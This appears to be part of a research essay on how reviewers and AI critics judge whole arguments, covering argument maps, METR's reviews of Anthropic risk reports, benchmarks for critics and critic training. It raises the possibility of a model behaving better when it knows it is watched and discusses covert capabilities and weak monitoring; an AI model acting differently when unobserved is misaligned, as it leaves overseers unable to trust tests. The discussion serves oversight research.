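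### A map of the six-sentence safety argument

In the six-sentence safety argument, a developer concludes that a model is safe to run servers overnight with nobody watching, because it passed 200 tests in support chats. The line-by-line critic remarked that the word "safe" could use a definition. Suppose the reviewer asks for one, and the developer answers that serious damage on more than one night in 1,000 would be unacceptable. The reviewer can then draw up this map:

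| | Claim | Where it comes from | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model had 200 opportunities to do harm in support chats. | Sentences 1 and 2 | D |
| B | It did no harm in any of them. | Sentence 3 | D |
| C | The scores are correct. | Sentence 4 | D |
| D | The model does harm in fewer than one support chat in 50. | Sentence 5 | G |
| E | The model does harm on servers no more often than in support chats. | Unstated | G |
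| F | The model behaves as well when nobody is watching. | Unstated | G |
| G | The model will do serious damage on no more than one night in 1,000. | Sentence 6, with "safe" made exact | Conclusion |

Nothing in the table supports E, which is the gap that the line-by-line critic missed.

F comes from comparing sentence 4 with sentence 6. Two people read every transcript of the tests, but nobody will be watching the servers. If the model could tell that people would read its replies, it may have behaved better than it otherwise would have.

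Even if E and F are true, a gap also remains between D and G, which makes the critic's request for a definition much more important than it seemed. The developer's arithmetic correctly rules out a failure rate of one in 50, but a model that did harm that often would damage the servers about seven nights a year, and the developer cares about a far lower rate. A model that does harm one time in 200 has a 37% chance of passing all 200 tests. The model would have to pass about 4,000 tests for the developer to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 as firmly as one in 50.

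Next, the reviewer asks what the developer might know but hasn't reported, such as how many versions of the model took these tests before one passed them all. A version that does harm one time in 50 has a 1.8% chance of passing. If the developer had tried 40 such versions, there would be about an even chance that at least one passed by luck. D would be false for that version, even though the first four sentences would still be true of it.

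Finally, the reviewer applies the same reasoning to a different subject. For example, a learner driver answers 200 multiple-choice questions about road safety, each with a dangerous option, and gets them all right. Two examiners check the answers. By the same reasoning, the learner is safe to drive a truck overnight with nobody in the passenger seat. This conclusion is plainly unjustified, so the developer has to explain how the model differs from the learner. The developer might reply that a model uses the same skills to write a reply as to type a server command. That may be true, but it is a new premise that needs its own evidence.

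### Argument maps and structured proofs

Philosophy teachers often have students draw such maps as diagrams, with lines from each reason to the claim it supports. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied a 12-week undergraduate seminar that taught the technique. Students mapped arguments with software, and each week they met to analyze excerpts from philosophy papers and received individual feedback. Their scores on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those of a comparison group. Graders who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also preferred the essays by those who had.

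These are large effects for a single course, but the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random. The weekly feedback may have helped as much as the diagrams. An LSAT question contains only a paragraph or so of argument, so the study doesn't show that mapping helps people find flaws in a 90-page report.

Leslie Lamport has long advocated writing mathematical proofs as a hierarchy of numbered steps. The top level has a few steps, each with its own proof, which may consist of smaller steps. For each step, the author names the earlier steps and assumptions it uses. The last step at every level has to show that the steps before it establish what the author set out to prove at that level.

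In the proof about whole numbers, one section covers odd numbers and another covers multiples of 4. In Lamport's format, the author would need a final step such as "every whole number is odd or a multiple of 4, so the theorem follows." That step is obviously false, because numbers like 2 and 6 are neither, so the flaw in the proof's structure now appears as an error in a single step.

Lamport's evidence that rewriting a proof in structured form helps find errors is mostly his own experience. In a 1995 essay, he recalls expanding a half-page proof from a well-known topology textbook for a class and discovering, after five pages, that it was wrong. About twenty years later, he wanted an example of a convincing but incorrect proof, so he looked it up again, reread it several times and found nothing wrong. Then he began to rewrite it as a structured proof and found the error within minutes. We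 can't tell from one anecdote how often the method works, but the comparison is unusually good because the same person had just failed to find the error by reading.

### Reconstruction by language models

Language models can draft reconstructions too. In *DeepA2* (2021), Betz and Richardson trained a small model to turn a passage of argument into premises and a conclusion that follows from them. The model fills in missing premises, translates the inference into logical notation, and quotes the parts of the passage it used. Betz and Richardson generated most of the passages automatically from valid arguments, so they knew what a good reconstruction should contain.

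The model could reconstruct an argument in different orders, such as finding the reasons first or the conclusion first. Depending on the order, about 94% to 97% of its reconstructions of simple arguments were logically valid, compared with 59% to 70% for arguments with complex inferences. A separate score for how closely the reconstructed conclusions matched those in the passage ranged from about 0.30 to 0.47 for simple arguments, but only from −0.15 to 0.16 for complex ones. A valid reconstruction of a complex passage therefore did not necessarily recover the author's argument.

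Current models would presumably do much better. Dycke and Gurevych later used a general-purpose model, GPT-4o-mini, to extract the research logic of entire papers, though they did this to plant flaws rather than find them.

When a text is too long to read, an overseer might try to reconstruct its argument from a summary. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The model summarizes short sections, then summarizes those summaries, repeating this until a single summary covers the book. People could rate the model's work quickly without having read the book, because they only had to compare each summary with the short section or earlier summaries it came from.

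Wu and colleagues found that about 5% of the resulting summaries were as good as ones people had written. The summaries contained much of the important information but often read more like a list of events than a coherent account. This is a serious problem for a reviewer, who needs to know how the parts of an argument connect.

Summaries also drop qualifications. "The model passed all 200 safety tests" accurately summarizes several pages, but it omits that the tests were support chats. To find the flaw in the safety argument, a reader needs to know both that and a detail from another chapter, that the model will be able to delete data on the servers. If each round of summarizing keeps a given detail 80% of the time, each of these details survives three rounds about 51% of the time. If they survive independently, both reach the final summary only about 26% of the time.

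A reviewer can use a summary to decide where to look, but should take each claim in the argument map from the original text, including any qualifiers.

### When a reviewer accepts the conclusion for different reasons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models. One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend. Its case that the risk is low consists of eight claims, some with several parts. Most of them address one of three conditions for a catastrophe:

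- The model has to be capable of it. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- The model has to be misaligned in a way that leads to serious harm. Anthropic claims that severe misalignment that it doesn't know about and that affects a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely, and that other types have low expected harm.
- The safeguards have to fail. Anthropic claims that they would probably prevent a catastrophe from most types of misalignment, and would be "somewhat likely" to do so for the unknown, pervasive type.

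The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats, and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low. The reviewers believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

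Suppose a critic had instead commented on each claim in turn. It might have written that the claim about capabilities was reasonable, the one about unknown misalignment was stated too confidently, and the one about safeguards needed better evidence. Even if all these comments were good, an overseer couldn't tell from them whether the conclusion still held. A catastrophe here requires all three conditions, so strong evidence against any one of them can support the conclusion by itself. If the claims were successive steps in a proof, one bad claim would invalidate the proof. To reach METR's judgment, a reviewer has to know how the claims are connected.

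The reasons for a conclusion also determine how long it will remain true. Suppose a developer estimates that a model has a 1% chance of being capable of a catastrophe, that a capable model has a 5% chance of attempting one, and that the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing to stop it. The overall risk is then 0.005%. A reviewer who trusts only the capability figure can still say that the risk is at most 1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable, the risk by the developer's figures is still only 0.25%, but the reviewer can no longer rule out a risk as high as 50%. Two people who agree about today's model could therefore disagree about its successor.

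Anthropic lists four limitations of its case, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. A reader who thinks three separate barriers each give good protection would see this as one caveat among several. It is much more worrying for a reader who shares METR's view, because it concerns what METR considers the main reason for thinking the risk is low.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, could also see examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version could have reconstructed the argument perfectly and still trusted the safeguards too much. The reviewers based their fairly lightweight review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they may never have mapped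 the argument.

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* sets out that argument before assessing it, and finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One omission was the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. A critic could have approved every sentence about full automation without raising that possibility.

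METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the same subject in the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then. METR could give this answer only because it treated "the risk is low" and "the models have not reached the threshold" as separate conclusions.

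Anthropic's numbered claims at least give reviewers a starting point. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra complains that AI companies generally don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Without such claims, reviewers have to supply more of the structure themselves and have more chances to get it wrong.

### Rewriting a proof that an AI discovered

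A reviewer of a mathematical proof can replace parts of the argument as well as reconstruct it. In 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an internal research model to verify and improve some methods in cryptography. The model instead discovered an algorithm that refutes two standard assumptions in computer science. It worked without human input and produced 16 million tokens, or fragments of text. In September, Anthropic gave the algorithm to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, two experts on such problems.

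One of the assumptions was that 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, takes about n² steps. The other was that finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network takes about n³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduces these step counts to n^1.9992 and n^2.9995.

The argument's central theorem gives a fast way to compute selected entries in the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) without computing the rest. This leads to a faster algorithm for the Exact Triangle problem, which asks whether a network with a number on each connection contains a triangle whose three numbers add up to zero. That algorithm in turn gives faster ones for 3SUM and shortest routes. Computer scientists call each of these steps a reduction, and they had published many of them years earlier.

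Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept essentially the same central algorithm but made several changes to the rest:

- They presented the algorithm differently and chose other numerical parameters.
- The AI had supplied its own reduction from Exact Triangle to the matrix problem. They used known reductions instead, with slight modifications, which connect the result more closely to earlier work.
- They left out algorithms that were slightly faster but much more complicated, some of which they had produced with Claude during the project.
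- They avoided the specialized language of tensors. This helps readers who don't know it, but that language also tends to hide the features of the algorithm on which this proof depends.
- They strengthened the central theorem so that a program can prepare the two matrices in advance and then quickly compute any entry that someone asks for. This allowed them to refute several further conjectures.

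Their account of the structure also explains why the final improvements are so small. For Exact Triangle, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9983, a saving of 0.0017. The reduction from 3SUM keeps about half of that saving, and the one from shortest routes keeps about a third. Each reduction is correct, so a line-by-line critic would find nothing to object to, but a reviewer who looks at the whole chain can see where most of the improvement is lost. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out a more direct approach that would keep the entire saving for the shortest-route problem.

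After Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished their paper, Anthropic used an internal model to check its main results in Lean, including all the earlier results they depend on. The formal version covers Exact Triangle, 3SUM, shortest paths and two related problems. The paper does not list the stronger version of the central theorem, or the further conjectures that version refutes, among the formalized results.

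A second rewriting followed on October 14. In *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, Karingula and Lovett (2026) used a large group of AI agents to look for the simplest explanation they could find. They build the central theorem by applying one rule repeatedly. Each entry of the product is the sum of six smaller products from a shared pool, minus one product that only that entry uses. Their method requires each product in the pool to be used in at least 81 entries, which is why computing them together saves so much work. For 3SUM, they also use a more direct reduction that skips Exact Triangle.

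Karingula and Lovett's simpler proof shows only that some improvement of this kind is possible, and the improvement it obtains is smaller. Readers can start with it to learn why 3SUM is easier than researchers had thought, but the figure of 1.9992 requires the proof by Alman and Vassilevska Williams.

### When the reconstruction is better than the original

A reviewer who reconstructs an argument may end up judging a different one. Philosophers often recommend interpreting an argument in its strongest form. This is sensible for someone who wants to know whether the conclusion is true, but it can mislead an overseer who has to decide whether the author has justified it. In the safety argument, a generous reviewer might assume that the developer tried the model on a copy of the servers, add this as a premise, and approve.

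Alman and Vassilevska Williams did not use the AI's reduction, so we can't tell from their paper whether that reduction was correct. This hardly matters in mathematics, because the theorem is true either way, but it could matter a lot in a safety case. If METR had reported only that it agreed the risk was low, readers might have concluded that it also trusted Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic could have relied on the same evidence for a more capable model.

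The reviewer can also introduce errors. A reviewer who misses the statement that every test gave the model an opportunity to do harm might object that the tests were too easy. AI critics can make such mistakes too, and their fluent, orderly writing may make the mistakes hard to spot. The results from *DeepA2* show that checking the reconstruction's validity is not enough, because a valid argument may not be the one the author made.

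One safeguard is to attach a quotation from the source to every claim in the map and label anything the reviewer added. The map of the safety argument does this by giving sentence numbers and marking E and F as unstated. The overseer can then check each claim without reading the entire document. But the overseer can't tell from the quotations what the reviewer left out, so somebody should also go through the source and check where each passage belongs in the map. If the reviewer had written only that the model passed 200 tests, the person checking would easily notice that the sentence about support chats had no place in the map.

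An overseer can also have two reviewers, preferably not two copies of one AI model, reconstruct the argument separately. If their reconstructions differ, one reviewer may have made a mistake, or the text may be too vague to support a single reading, as Deolalikar's paper was.

Authors can correct a reviewer's misunderstandings directly. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. The review set out Anthropic's case before assessing it, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. While METR was preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied further evidence, and both organizations revised their documents after the exchange.

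It is best to ask for this confirmation before telling the author what is wrong, because a developer who doesn't yet know about the problem with the support chats has no reason to avoid saying what "safe" means. Cross-examination in debate works for the same reason.

The author should be able to correct the reviewer's account of the argument but not control the verdict. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. Readers have to trust this account in part, because they would never have seen a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

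If a reviewer's reconstruction supplies a better premise, the developer may also adopt it and say that this was what the report meant. The reviewer then has to check the new premise against the evidence like any other, and keep a record of what the report originally said. When Anthropic planned to revise its February report in response to criticism, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix explaining the differences.

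## How can one measure whether a critic has grasped the whole argument?

A critic can reconstruct an argument neatly, or make many correct criticisms, without noticing the flaw that matters. Researchers usually evaluate critics by counting how many known flaws they report, but the total depends heavily on what qualifies as reporting a flaw.

Some planted-error tests give credit only for a comment that quotes the altered passage. This rule works well for a wrong sign but badly for the safety argument about support chats and servers, where a critic could, without quoting anything, point out that nothing shows how the model behaves on servers. If the researchers planted a flaw by deleting a passage, there is no altered text to quote. Such a test could give a low score on structural flaws to a critic that found them all.

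A critic scores higher when its review doesn't have to match the known error exactly. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had AI systems review 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of errors. An AI judge compared each review with the authors' explanation of the error. The best system found 16% of the errors when its review had to describe exactly the same problem, and 26% when a similar problem was enough. In one case, the author blamed a flaw in Lemma 9, and the review said the proof relied on Lemmas 7 and 9, which were not convincing. The review got no credit under the strict rule, although an editor would probably have found it useful.

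A lenient judge can also credit a critic with finding an error it did not find. To choose a judge, Teo and colleagues showed several models an AI's critical notes on an unaltered paper and asked whether the notes identified a contradiction that existed only in an altered copy. The correct answer was always no. In one altered copy, a scaling factor was missing from an equation. GPT-4.1 answered yes every time because the AI had criticized the factor as arbitrary in its notes.

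A low score may also reflect a limit on the number of comments, as Kim and colleagues found with GPT-5.4.

### Planted contradictions in 257 papers

In their main experiment, Teo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to map each of 257 AI conference papers as a network in which evidence, methods and smaller claims support the main claims. They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite single paragraphs to contradict points that were different numbers of links away from a main claim. This produced 1,164 altered papers with one contradiction each. In one of them, the improved algorithms are slower than the originals, whereas in the real paper the two are equally fast.

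The researchers' own system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, outlines the paper, takes detailed notes and then writes a review. They compared it with older programs, including a simple one called LLM-Review:

| System | Main claim | One link away | Two links | Three links | Four links | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system, four reviews | 73% | 47% | 32% | 27% | 21% | 41% |
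| The same, one review | 61% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 13% | 28% |
| LLM-Review with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 16% |
| LLM-Review with GPT-4.1 | 15% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 6% |

Claude did much better than GPT-4.1 in the same program, but only the GPT-4.1 version cut off long papers. The three separate readings seem to matter little, since the system still found 25% of the contradictions when one prompt asked for all three stages at once.

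In all four rows, the results are best for contradictions of a main claim, the opposite of what one would expect of critics that notice only details. However, the links measure how important a point is, not how many pages separate the conflicting statements. Authors usually repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a statement that contradicts a main claim conflicts with several passages. A reviewer might also notice a contradiction about a minor detail and decide not to mention it.

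Planted contradictions may be easier to spot than real ones. People who rated 50 of them judged that 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding sentences and that 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A critic can notice an awkward sentence without having followed the argument. Teo and colleagues reasonably argue that this makes the low scores more worrying, but it also makes a high score like 73% harder to interpret.

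The AI judge probably lowered the scores a little. In 50 reviews that had correctly identified the contradiction, it recognized this 87% of the time. If that rate held throughout, the system's true score would be about 47% rather than 41%.

### Agreement with human reviewers

Many researchers score an AI reviewer by how closely it agrees with human referees. If the referees missed a contradiction, the AI gets no credit for finding it, and may even lose points for making a comment that none of them made.

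In Teo and colleagues' comparison, AgentReview, a program that simulates peer review, wrote the reviews that most resembled human ones, both in wording and in the topics of their criticisms. But it found only 6% of the planted contradictions.

Scores for the paper as a whole can be just as misleading. On submissions to one conference, another program, AI Reviewer, agreed with human scores slightly better than the researchers' own system did (a correlation of 0.44 versus 0.43). Yet it found fewer than 7% of the contradictions, while their system found 41%. A reviewer can apparently rate papers much as people do while missing most of what is wrong with them. It can also be right to reject a proof but give the wrong reason, as GPT-5.5 did for about a quarter of the invalid proofs it rejected.

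### Comparing flawed and sound versions

A paired test uses two versions of each document that are identical except that one contains a flaw. Suppose that in 60 of 100 flawed versions and 45 of 100 sound ones, a critic objects that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. Its recall is 60%, but the flaw raised the rate of objections by only 15 percentage points.

How often a critic wrongly objects to sound documents matters a great deal to an overseer, because most documents may be free of the flaw. If 100 of 1,000 documents have it, a critic that objects to 60% of flawed documents and 45% of sound ones will make 60 correct objections and 405 wrong ones, so only 13% of its objections will be right. A second critic that objects to 40% of flawed documents and 5% of sound ones will miss more flaws, but it will make 40 correct objections and 45 wrong ones, so 47% will be right.

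The totals also leave out how the critic judged each pair. The first critic's 15-point difference could come from 20 pairs in which it objected only to the flawed version and 5 in which it objected only to the sound one, or from 33 and 18 such pairs. If the flaw had no effect on the critic, a split as uneven as 20–5 would occur about 0.4% of the time, and one as uneven as 33–18 about 5% of the time. With the 33–18 split, the critic's verdict often changes for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

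Sound versions of papers are most useful for testing general criticisms, such as a call for more evidence, because these apply to almost any paper. They matter less for specific criticisms. When Teo and colleagues' judge assessed reviews of unaltered papers, it marked them as finding the contradiction, which those papers did not contain, only 0.1% of the time.

### Testing whether models notice missing text

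*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can tell what is missing from a text. The model receives the original and a copy with about 10% of the lines missing, and has to list the missing lines. The texts are poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to computer code.

The score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average of 71 out of 100, and no model scored above 40 on the code. The researchers also ran three models on a version of the test in which they inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines. These models scored about 99 or higher on the poems and at least 86 on the code. Their scores were 57% lower on average when they had to find removed lines.

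Fu and colleagues suspect that the models' attention mechanism, which links pieces of text to one another, has nothing to link to when a line is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 36% on average, which fits this explanation.

*AbsenceBench* tested 2025 models on a task that a simple program could do perfectly by comparing two files. A reviewer of a safety argument has a harder task, because there is no complete original to compare it with. But a missing premise often leaves a visible gap in the reasoning, which may make it easier to notice than a missing line of verse. So a model's score on *AbsenceBench* is a poor guide to how well it would find omissions in an argument.

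Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, ran a more realistic test in which an AI judge read the transcript of a medical consultation and a note meant to summarize it. The researchers removed a fact from 293 notes and added or altered one in 202, keeping a sound version of each note for comparison. Across eight versions of the judge, the note with an added or altered fact received the worse rating in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. The note with a missing fact received the worse rating in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. One version of the judge flagged 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the sound ones.

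The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive of these methods caught 37% of the omissions and flagged 6% of the sound notes. Some of the improvement may have come from the model's reasoning mode, which this method used and the eight standard judges did not. With a list of facts, a judge can find an omission by checking one item at a time, much as reconstructing an argument lets a reviewer check an unstated premise. But reviewers of arguments rarely have a transcript from which to make such a list.

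Fox and colleagues also found it hard to plant an omission. They tried to remove every trace of a fact 126 times, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Often the note still contained the fact somewhere else. The same could easily happen in a long report. If researchers delete a warning from page 3 but overlook a second copy on page 12, the test will mark a critic wrong for correctly reporting no omission.

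### Testing understanding directly

Mathematicians have long distinguished verifying a proof from understanding it. *Understanding in mathematics* (Hamami, 2024) quotes Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians who published under one name, as saying that checking each deduction is not enough to really understand a proof. A reader also needs to see why the author chose this chain of deductions over others.

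Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, divide understanding into seven parts, which teachers can test separately. Three are local and four concern the proof as a whole. Take the usual proof that √2 is irrational. Suppose √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even and we can write a = 2c. This gives b² = 2c², so b is even too, and the fraction wasn't in lowest terms after all. A teacher could ask:

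| What the question tests | Local or whole | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | Local | What does "in lowest terms" mean? |
| Logical status of statements | Local | Does the proof establish that √2 = a/b, or only suppose it? |
| Justification | Local | Why must a be even? |
| Main ideas | Whole | How would you summarize the proof in a sentence? |
| Components | Whole | Why does the proof need to show that b is even? |
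| Transfer of the method | Whole | Does the same method work for √3, and where does it fail for √4? |
| Examples | Whole | Which equation fails if a = 7 and b = 5? |

The question about √4 also tests whether the reader can tell when an argument would also prove something false. √4 is 2, which is rational, so any version of the proof that seems to show √4 is irrational must contain a mistake.

The two kinds of score can move in opposite directions. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) found that students who read proofs organized around their main ideas were better at choosing a good summary but somewhat worse at justifying individual steps. Davies (2020), however, argues in *Comparative Judgment and Proof* that understanding a proof is a single ability for beginning undergraduates. Even if that is true, it may not hold for AI models, which often have a different mix of strengths.

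Researchers could put questions like these to an AI critic, but they would need to use unfamiliar arguments, since every large model has been trained on many explanations of the √2 proof. *Ender* (2026), a paper about a tool for geometry students, uses a bank of 38 questions that would be easy to adapt. One asks for the first wrong step, and another asks whether the proof has established enough to justify its conclusion. If a critic answered the first type well and the second badly, that would be consistent with the claim that AI catches details but misses the whole argument.

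Understanding an argument and finding its flaws are different abilities. Cristopher Moore raised one of the best objections to Deolalikar's proof while admitting he couldn't follow its logic. A student might also summarize a flawed proof perfectly and believe it.

### Rating arguments when nobody knows the answer

Many arguments that overseers care about concern questions with no agreed answer, so researchers compare how AI models and people judge the quality of the arguments. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches of about 600 words on a five-point scale. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. The better models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to speeches written by computers.

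This collection could help separate local quality from overall quality. Some programs assembled speeches from arguments that people wrote, so the parts may be good even where the whole is hard to follow. Speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, may flow better but have weaker arguments. But the raters gave each speech only one score, for whether it was a good opening speech. A model could also get much of the ranking right by distinguishing expert debaters from GPT-2, which requires little grasp of an argument. A more informative test would compare each good speech with a copy whose paragraphs are in the wrong order.

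*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) collects 951 critiques of arguments about subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality measures how important the attacked point is to the argument, and strength measures how successful the attack is. The other scales cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, whether the critique sticks to one issue, and overall quality.

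Separating centrality from correctness is useful because many accurate criticisms don't matter much. One critique in the dataset is that approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of, still forces voters to think strategically. Four experts gave it 0.96 or more for correctness but only 0.33 to 0.50 for centrality, and 0.27 to 0.35 overall. The error counts used in most planted-error tests would give it the same weight as a criticism that destroys the argument.

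In another example, a model falls for a plausible critique of an argument that tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that Bertie ought to do whatever she believes he ought to do. Three experts rated the objection between 0 and 0.05 overall, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. The objection points to a suspicious word in one line, but seeing why it fails requires working out what each premise contributes to the conclusion.

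Cooper and colleagues also measured how often models put two critiques of the same argument in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the main expert rated very differently. GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, about half the 0.173 that random ratings produce. Reasoning modes made little difference. Cooper and colleagues warn that models might do well by recognizing style, because most of the AI-written critiques are weak and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong.

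In August 2026, the team released a set of tests that includes a larger version of the dataset, called LMCA. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this version contains 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The experts don't agree perfectly with each other, so the team estimates the highest achievable score is about 85.

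LMCA tests whether a model can judge critiques, not whether it can write them. To evaluate a critic, experts could use the same scales to rate the critiques it writes. A critic that scored high on correctness but low on centrality would be checking lines well but missing what the argument depends on.

### A test that separates distance, type and severity

To find out whether distance itself causes trouble, researchers have to change it without changing anything else. Suppose a study of a teaching method says that no student saw the exam questions in advance, and later thanks the students for helping to write them. The researchers could make several versions of the study:

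- **Distance:** the two sentences are on the same page, five pages apart or fifty pages apart. The wording and total length stay the same.
- **Severity:** the exam results are either the study's only evidence or a side result that its conclusion doesn't need.
- **Type of flaw:** the researchers replace the contradiction with a term whose meaning shifts, or with a missing premise that a reader would notice only by comparing two passages.
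- **Sound control:** the study thanks the teachers instead of the students, and everything else is identical.

With three distances, two levels of severity and three types of flaw, each study has 18 flawed versions. If each flawed version has a matching version without the flaw, 50 studies produce 1,800 documents. Comparing two combinations of distance, severity and type would use 50 flawed documents for each, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Comparing all the flaws contained on one page with all those whose parts are fifty pages apart would use 300 flawed documents for each distance and reduce the margin to about 8 points. The margin would be somewhat larger if results for the same study tend to agree.

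An AI critic can read every version of a study without remembering the others. A human expert can fairly read only one, so the researchers would need many more experts. The experts would still be worth recruiting, because without them the researchers couldn't tell whether only AI critics do worse as the distance increases.

Judges who don't know which version a critic read should decide whether its comments would lead the author to the flaw, whether or not they quote the text. The critic may make any number of comments but should have to rank them by importance. If it ranks a fatal contradiction thirtieth, it noticed the problem but didn't understand what depended on it.

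The critic should also say whether the study's conclusion still has enough support. The conclusion lacks support only when the exam is the sole evidence and the students helped to write it. It has enough support when the exam is a side result and in all the sound versions, so a critic that always rejects would get most of the answers wrong.

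## How can critics be trained to judge the whole argument?

A test that scores critics can also be used to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many critiques, a scoring rule called a reward rates each one, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. The critic learns whatever raises its score, so teaching it to find structural flaws requires a reward that depends on finding them.

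### Labels for answers and labels for steps

An outcome label records only whether the final answer is right. Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s and gets 1/4. The method is invalid, but an outcome label would mark the solution as correct, while a step label would mark the crossing-out as wrong. A model trained on outcome labels learns to predict which solutions reach the right answer, perhaps without learning why they do.

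In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared outcome labels with step labels. They concluded that outcome labels are efficient for getting few wrong answers, but that getting few reasoning errors as well requires step labels or an approximation of them. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels from human annotators.

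Much of the work since then has tried to do without the annotators. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method in which a model finishes a solution many times from a given step. The step's label is the share of endings that reach the right answer. This measures how often a step leads to the right answer, not whether it is valid, so an invalid step like crossing out the 6s would score well.

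*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gets its labels from Lean instead. A Claude model writes each proof with a matching line of Lean for every sentence. The model gets no feedback, so its mistakes stay in the proof. Steps before the first one that Lean rejects count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. A second model screens out proofs where the error was only in the Lean code. This produced 152,005 labels for 10,634 proofs.

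Before training, a small model labeled every step correctly in 48% of held-out proofs. Training on the Lean labels raised this to 75%, and the same amount of training on PRM800K raised it to 60%. Training the model to solve math problems made it better at solving them but left its labeling accuracy at 48%.

Labels like these can mark some structural flaws, because Lean rejects a proof that skips a case. Training on them also raised the model's score from 54% to 66% on judging whether whole competition proofs were fully correct, where guessing gives 50%, though four commercial models without this training scored 81% to 85%. But a checker can reject a proof because of a single bad step, so the higher score doesn't show that the model reconstructs arguments. The labels are also imperfect. Another AI reviewed 60 flagged steps from the two most common error categories and judged 26 of them sound.

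Nobody can run the six-sentence safety argument through Lean. An annotator could mark its last sentence as wrong, and a critic would then have to learn to compare that sentence with the earlier ones. But an annotator who looked at one sentence at a time would probably approve all six, and so would a critic trained on that annotator's labels.

### Rewarding the right verdict

A label that marks a whole proof as valid or invalid accounts for any flaw that makes the proof invalid, but it doesn't identify the flaw. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,904 proofs with such labels. They found that training could reinforce repetitive or broken reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict, because a model that guesses is right about half the time. They had a second model withhold the reward in these cases.

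After training, the smallest model rejected 57% of proofs with "incomplete logic flow", up from 43%, and 56% of proofs that relied on invented results, up from 41%. The figures imply that it accepted about 90% of valid proofs both before and after training, so it hadn't simply become more likely to reject any proof. The "incomplete logic flow" category may include both structural flaws and gaps that a reader can see in one place.

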